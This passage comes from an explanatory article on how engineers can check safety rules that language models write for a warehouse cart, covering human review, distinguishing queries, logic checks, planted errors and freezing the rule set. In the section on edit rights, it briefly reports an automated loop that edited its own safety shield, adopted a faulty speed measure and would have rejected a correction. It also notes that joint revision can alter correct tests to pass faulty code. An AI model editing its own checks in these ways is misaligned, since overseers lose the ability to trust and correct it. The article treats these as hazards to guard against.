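Adding readers helps less if they all miss the same errors. One function in the study returned the items that two lists had in common, each listed once. The incorrect assertion failed only when an item appeared more than once in the first list, and 10% of the programmers who saw it noticed the problem. With three such readers working independently, the chance that at least one would notice is 27%.

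Asking the model to explain its assertions in plain English didn't help overall. When an explanation left out part of an assertion, readers were less accurate than with an exact explanation and more confident than with no explanation. A comment such as "slows down near people" could have this effect if the code beside it covered only people in front of the cart.

Kaufman and Murali also asked ten other programmers to think aloud. When the programmers tried examples that might break an assertion, they usually did so to confirm a suspicion they already had. A warehouse could require readers to look for such an example before approving any rule, though the study didn't test this.

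The 49% figure doesn't directly measure how often readers would catch a dangerous rule, because every incorrect assertion in the study was too strict, rejecting at least one correct output. Assertions that were too loose but never too strict counted as correct but incomplete. The programmers' completeness ratings had a correlation of just 0.18 with how many bugs an assertion could catch, which is a poor sign for safety rules, where looseness is the more dangerous error.

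### Questions that separate two rules

People may find it easier to judge a behaviour than a formula. Suppose a language model has produced two versions of the cart's rule:

A: slow within 2 metres of a person

B: slow within 2 metres of a person ahead

If "ahead" means in the cart's path, the two versions in temporal logic are

A = G ¬(near ∧ fast)

B = G ¬(near ∧ ahead ∧ fast)

Both versions make the cart brake for someone standing in its way. They differ only when the cart is driving fast near a person who is not in its path. An engineer can therefore ask a supervisor a question that takes no knowledge of logic to answer: is it acceptable for the cart to pass 1 metre behind a worker at 2 metres per second while she is facing a shelf? If the supervisor says no, because the worker might step back, version B is wrong. If the supervisor says yes, version A is stricter than people intended.

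Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, automate this method:

1. A person labels a few behaviours as acceptable or unacceptable.
2. The software lists every formula up to a chosen size that agrees with those labels, and picks one as its current best guess.
3. It compares this guess with a rival and searches for a behaviour that one permits and the other forbids. If there is none, the two mean the same thing, and the software drops the rival.
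4. Otherwise, the person labels that behaviour, and the software deletes every formula that disagrees with the label.
5. It repeats the comparison until no remaining rival differs from its guess.

The method was tested on 36 rules, some of them in simulated environments such as an office and a taxi service. When the software compared every rival rule, it found the right rule, or an equivalent one, in all 180 runs. Including the initial ones, it needed an average of 16.2 labels when any sequence of events was possible and 12.5 in the simulated environments.

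Random testing was much worse at finding wrong rules. In a faster version of the method, which compared only three rivals at a time, 135 runs in the simulated environments ended with the wrong rule. Testing each of these rules on 60 random behaviours exposed 3 of them, and testing each on 300 exposed 21. If the cart rarely passes behind anyone, a month of ordinary deliveries may not reveal that it is following version B.

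In these experiments, a program that always answered correctly stood in for the human supervisor. A real supervisor will sometimes make mistakes, and one wrong answer deletes the right rule. If each of 16 answers had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake would be 56%. Engineers would therefore need to repeat important questions or ask more than one person.

The software's questions are also limited to the terms in its vocabulary. If those terms are "near", "ahead" and "fast", the questions will never cover a kneeling worker or a fire exit. They also won't cover whether "near" should mean 1 metre or 2, unless someone gives the software both definitions.

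### Checking the logic

Software can find some errors without human input. It can test for rules that no behaviour could break, rules that no behaviour could satisfy, and rules that contradict each other.

These tests need a model of the cart as well as the rule. In the earlier unit-error example, the code compared a distance in millimetres with the number 2. The formula itself is fine, because a cart that was both "near" and "fast" would break it. The error appears only when the software searches the situations the cart can reach and finds that the cart never comes within 2 millimetres of anyone, so it can never break the rule. Roy and Huang found the reverse problem in their simulated office, where some formulas required the agent to start in a place where it never started, so no possible run could satisfy them.

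Contradictions between constraints can depend on timing. Suppose one rule makes a cart stop whenever someone is within 2 metres, and another forbids it to stop in front of the fire exit. A cart that stays away from the exit can obey both, so a simple test finds no contradiction. But if someone steps out while the cart is crossing in front of the exit, it has to break one of them. To catch this, engineers need to calculate the controlled-invariant safe set for all the rules together, which is the set of states from which the cart can keep obeying every rule.

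Version B of the speed rule would pass all of these tests, and so would a limit of 1 metre instead of 2. Logic checks take little effort and are worth running on every rule, but they can't show that a rule is the one people wanted.

### Planting errors

Engineers can measure how well a check works by planting errors and counting how many it finds. Suppose they plant 20 errors in a constraint set, and a reader finds 10 of them along with 3 real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the set contained about 6 real errors, so about 3 remain. An overconfident reader would also learn something useful from finding only 10 of the 20.

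However, planted errors may be a poor guide to the mistakes language models make. In *mutation testing*, software makes small changes to a program, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and engineers count how many of these changes their tests detect. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* compared planted faults of this kind with 6,066 hard-to-find faults that language models had made by accident. The researchers chose sets of tests that detected as many of the planted faults as possible. These sets included an input that triggered the model's own fault in only about 32% of cases, and they detected the fault in 1% to 2% of cases, mainly because the tests' expected answers were wrong.

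A warehouse should therefore plant mistakes that models have made, which it can collect from rejected translations. For the cart, these might include replacing "person" with "standing person", using the requested speed instead of the measured speed, or leaving out a rule.

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews 83 studies in which a language model wrote or performed a check on software. The studies most often judged a check by how closely it resembled a known correct one, rather than by whether it caught planted faults. Resemblance is a bad measure for safety rules, since versions A and B of the cart's rule differ by only one word.

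### Writing rules from the requirement alone

A model that writes the rules without seeing the reward can't copy mistakes from it.

*From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (Ma and Eistv, 2026) reports a small pilot study based on ten real bugs from a Java library. Ma and Eistv described the correct behaviour in ordinary language, and five language models wrote code to check that behaviour without seeing the program. On average, their checks agreed with a human-written reference in 66% to 89% of test cases, depending on the model. All five models were perfect on a rule about time zones, but none did well on one that involved counting digits to choose a type of number. The study didn't include models that could see the program, so it can't show whether hiding it helped. Ma and Eistv advise against using such checks in place of manually reviewed ones in safety-critical code.

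Hiding the program is of little use if the model doesn't have a full requirement to work from. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, had language models write 48 short programs from brief requests, and 30 of the programs were faulty. Another model then wrote tests without using the programs' code to decide the correct answers. The researchers varied its instructions:

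| What the test writer received | Faulty programs caught, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| The brief request | 0 |
| The brief request and an instruction to plan the tests first | 2 |
| The brief request and an instruction to test edge cases and invalid inputs | 18 |
| The full requirements as a paragraph | 27 |
| The full requirements as a list, with one test for each | 30 |

Writing tests from the full list of requirements also reduced false alarms. On three trickier tasks, these tests rejected correct code 0% of the time, compared with 33% for tests written from the brief request and the edge-case instruction.

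These results favour written requirements partly because the researchers chose tasks where the brief request left out important cases. On four new tasks, the list caught 9 of 12 faulty programs. When the researchers removed the requirements about invalid inputs, the list caught only 6 of the original 30 faulty programs. The remaining tests were still accurate, but they didn't cover the removed requirements. A constraint writer with no requirement about fire exits would probably overlook them too.

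For the cart, engineers could give the model a numbered list of requirements and a definition of every sensor reading, but not the reward or the training results. Mughal and Bilal suggest asking what someone could cite to defend a check's result. Just over half of the studies they reviewed used checks that relied on no external specification. A warehouse could require every generated rule to cite the requirement behind it. If the model proposes a rule without one, a person can decide whether to add the requirement.

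### Edit rights and freezing

A check applies only to the version of the rules that people examined, so someone has to control later changes. The warehouse's safety staff should own the constraint set, including the cost budget, the shield's code, the violation counter and the definitions of sensor readings. The delivery team and the language model can propose changes, but only the safety staff can approve them. File permissions should enforce this, because a model may not follow an instruction in its prompt.

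The safety staff should freeze the constraint set before training starts on the first reward. The earlier loop that could edit both the reward and the shield adopted a faulty measure of speed and would have rejected the correction. Removing the loop's write access to the constraint set prevents both.

Haeri and Ghelichi provide some evidence for this from software. They built a system that revised programs and tests together, and it produced correct programs 72% of the time. A system that used separate edge-case tests did equally well, and one that used tests based on the full requirements reached 100%. They attribute the first system's result mainly to tests that missed less obvious cases, but add that joint revision can also change a correct test to match a faulty program. They don't report how often this happened.

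There is also a statistical reason to freeze the rules. Suppose a person labels P randomly chosen behaviours and a rule agrees with every label. Roy and Huang prove that, with confidence 1 − δ, the rule is wrong about at most this share of such behaviours:

ln(1/δ) / P

At 95% confidence, 60 labels give a limit of 5%, and about 3,000 give 0.1%. The proof requires engineers to choose the rule before anyone draws the test behaviours, so if they change it after seeing the results, they need a fresh set. The limit covers only behaviours like those in the test, and a new reward can lead the cart into different ones.

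A drawback of freezing the rules is that a known gap stays open until the safety staff approve a correction. They can speed up safe changes by having software test whether the new rules imply the old ones. If the new rules do, the change permits nothing that was previously forbidden, and the staff mainly need to check that the cart can still obey the rules and do its job. If they don't, the software can show a behaviour the change would newly permit. If someone proposed replacing version A with version B, for example, it would show the cart speeding past behind the worker's back, and the safety staff could decide whether to allow that.

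This comparison has to include the definitions behind each term. If someone redefines "fast" to count only forward speed, the formula G ¬(near ∧ fast) stays the same, but it no longer prohibits the cart from sliding sideways past people at high speed.

### Is the review worth the labour?

The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study spent an average of 133.5 seconds on each question. At that rate, three people could each read a 40-rule constraint set in about 4.5 hours of combined work. If the safety terms were in the reward instead, one person would need about 15 hours to read a single term in each of Eureka's 400 candidate rewards, and would have to start again for the next task. Keeping the rules separate therefore saves a lot of reviewing, whether a person or a model writes them.

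Checking every rule is harder for a system like RoboGuard. If its map changed 500 times in a shift, one person would need over 18 hours to check one new rule for each change. People can't review each of these rules, but they can test the model that writes the rules on a sample of maps and keep a fixed set of human-written rules in force alongside the generated ones.

These times are also optimistic, because readers working at that speed missed half of the incorrect assertions. Distinguishing questions would add more time. If a supervisor spent 30 seconds on each of 16 questions per rule, one rule would take 8 minutes and 40 rules more than 5 hours.

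Machine translation probably saves no time on the cart's speed rule, because an engineer who knows temporal logic can write the formula faster than they could properly check a generated one. Translation is more useful when the people who know the requirements can't write formulas, or when a company has to adapt many rules to many sites. A model can also suggest rules that people have missed. A supervisor could check a proposed rule about the fire exit in a few minutes, and that would be worth doing even if most of the model's other suggestions were useless.
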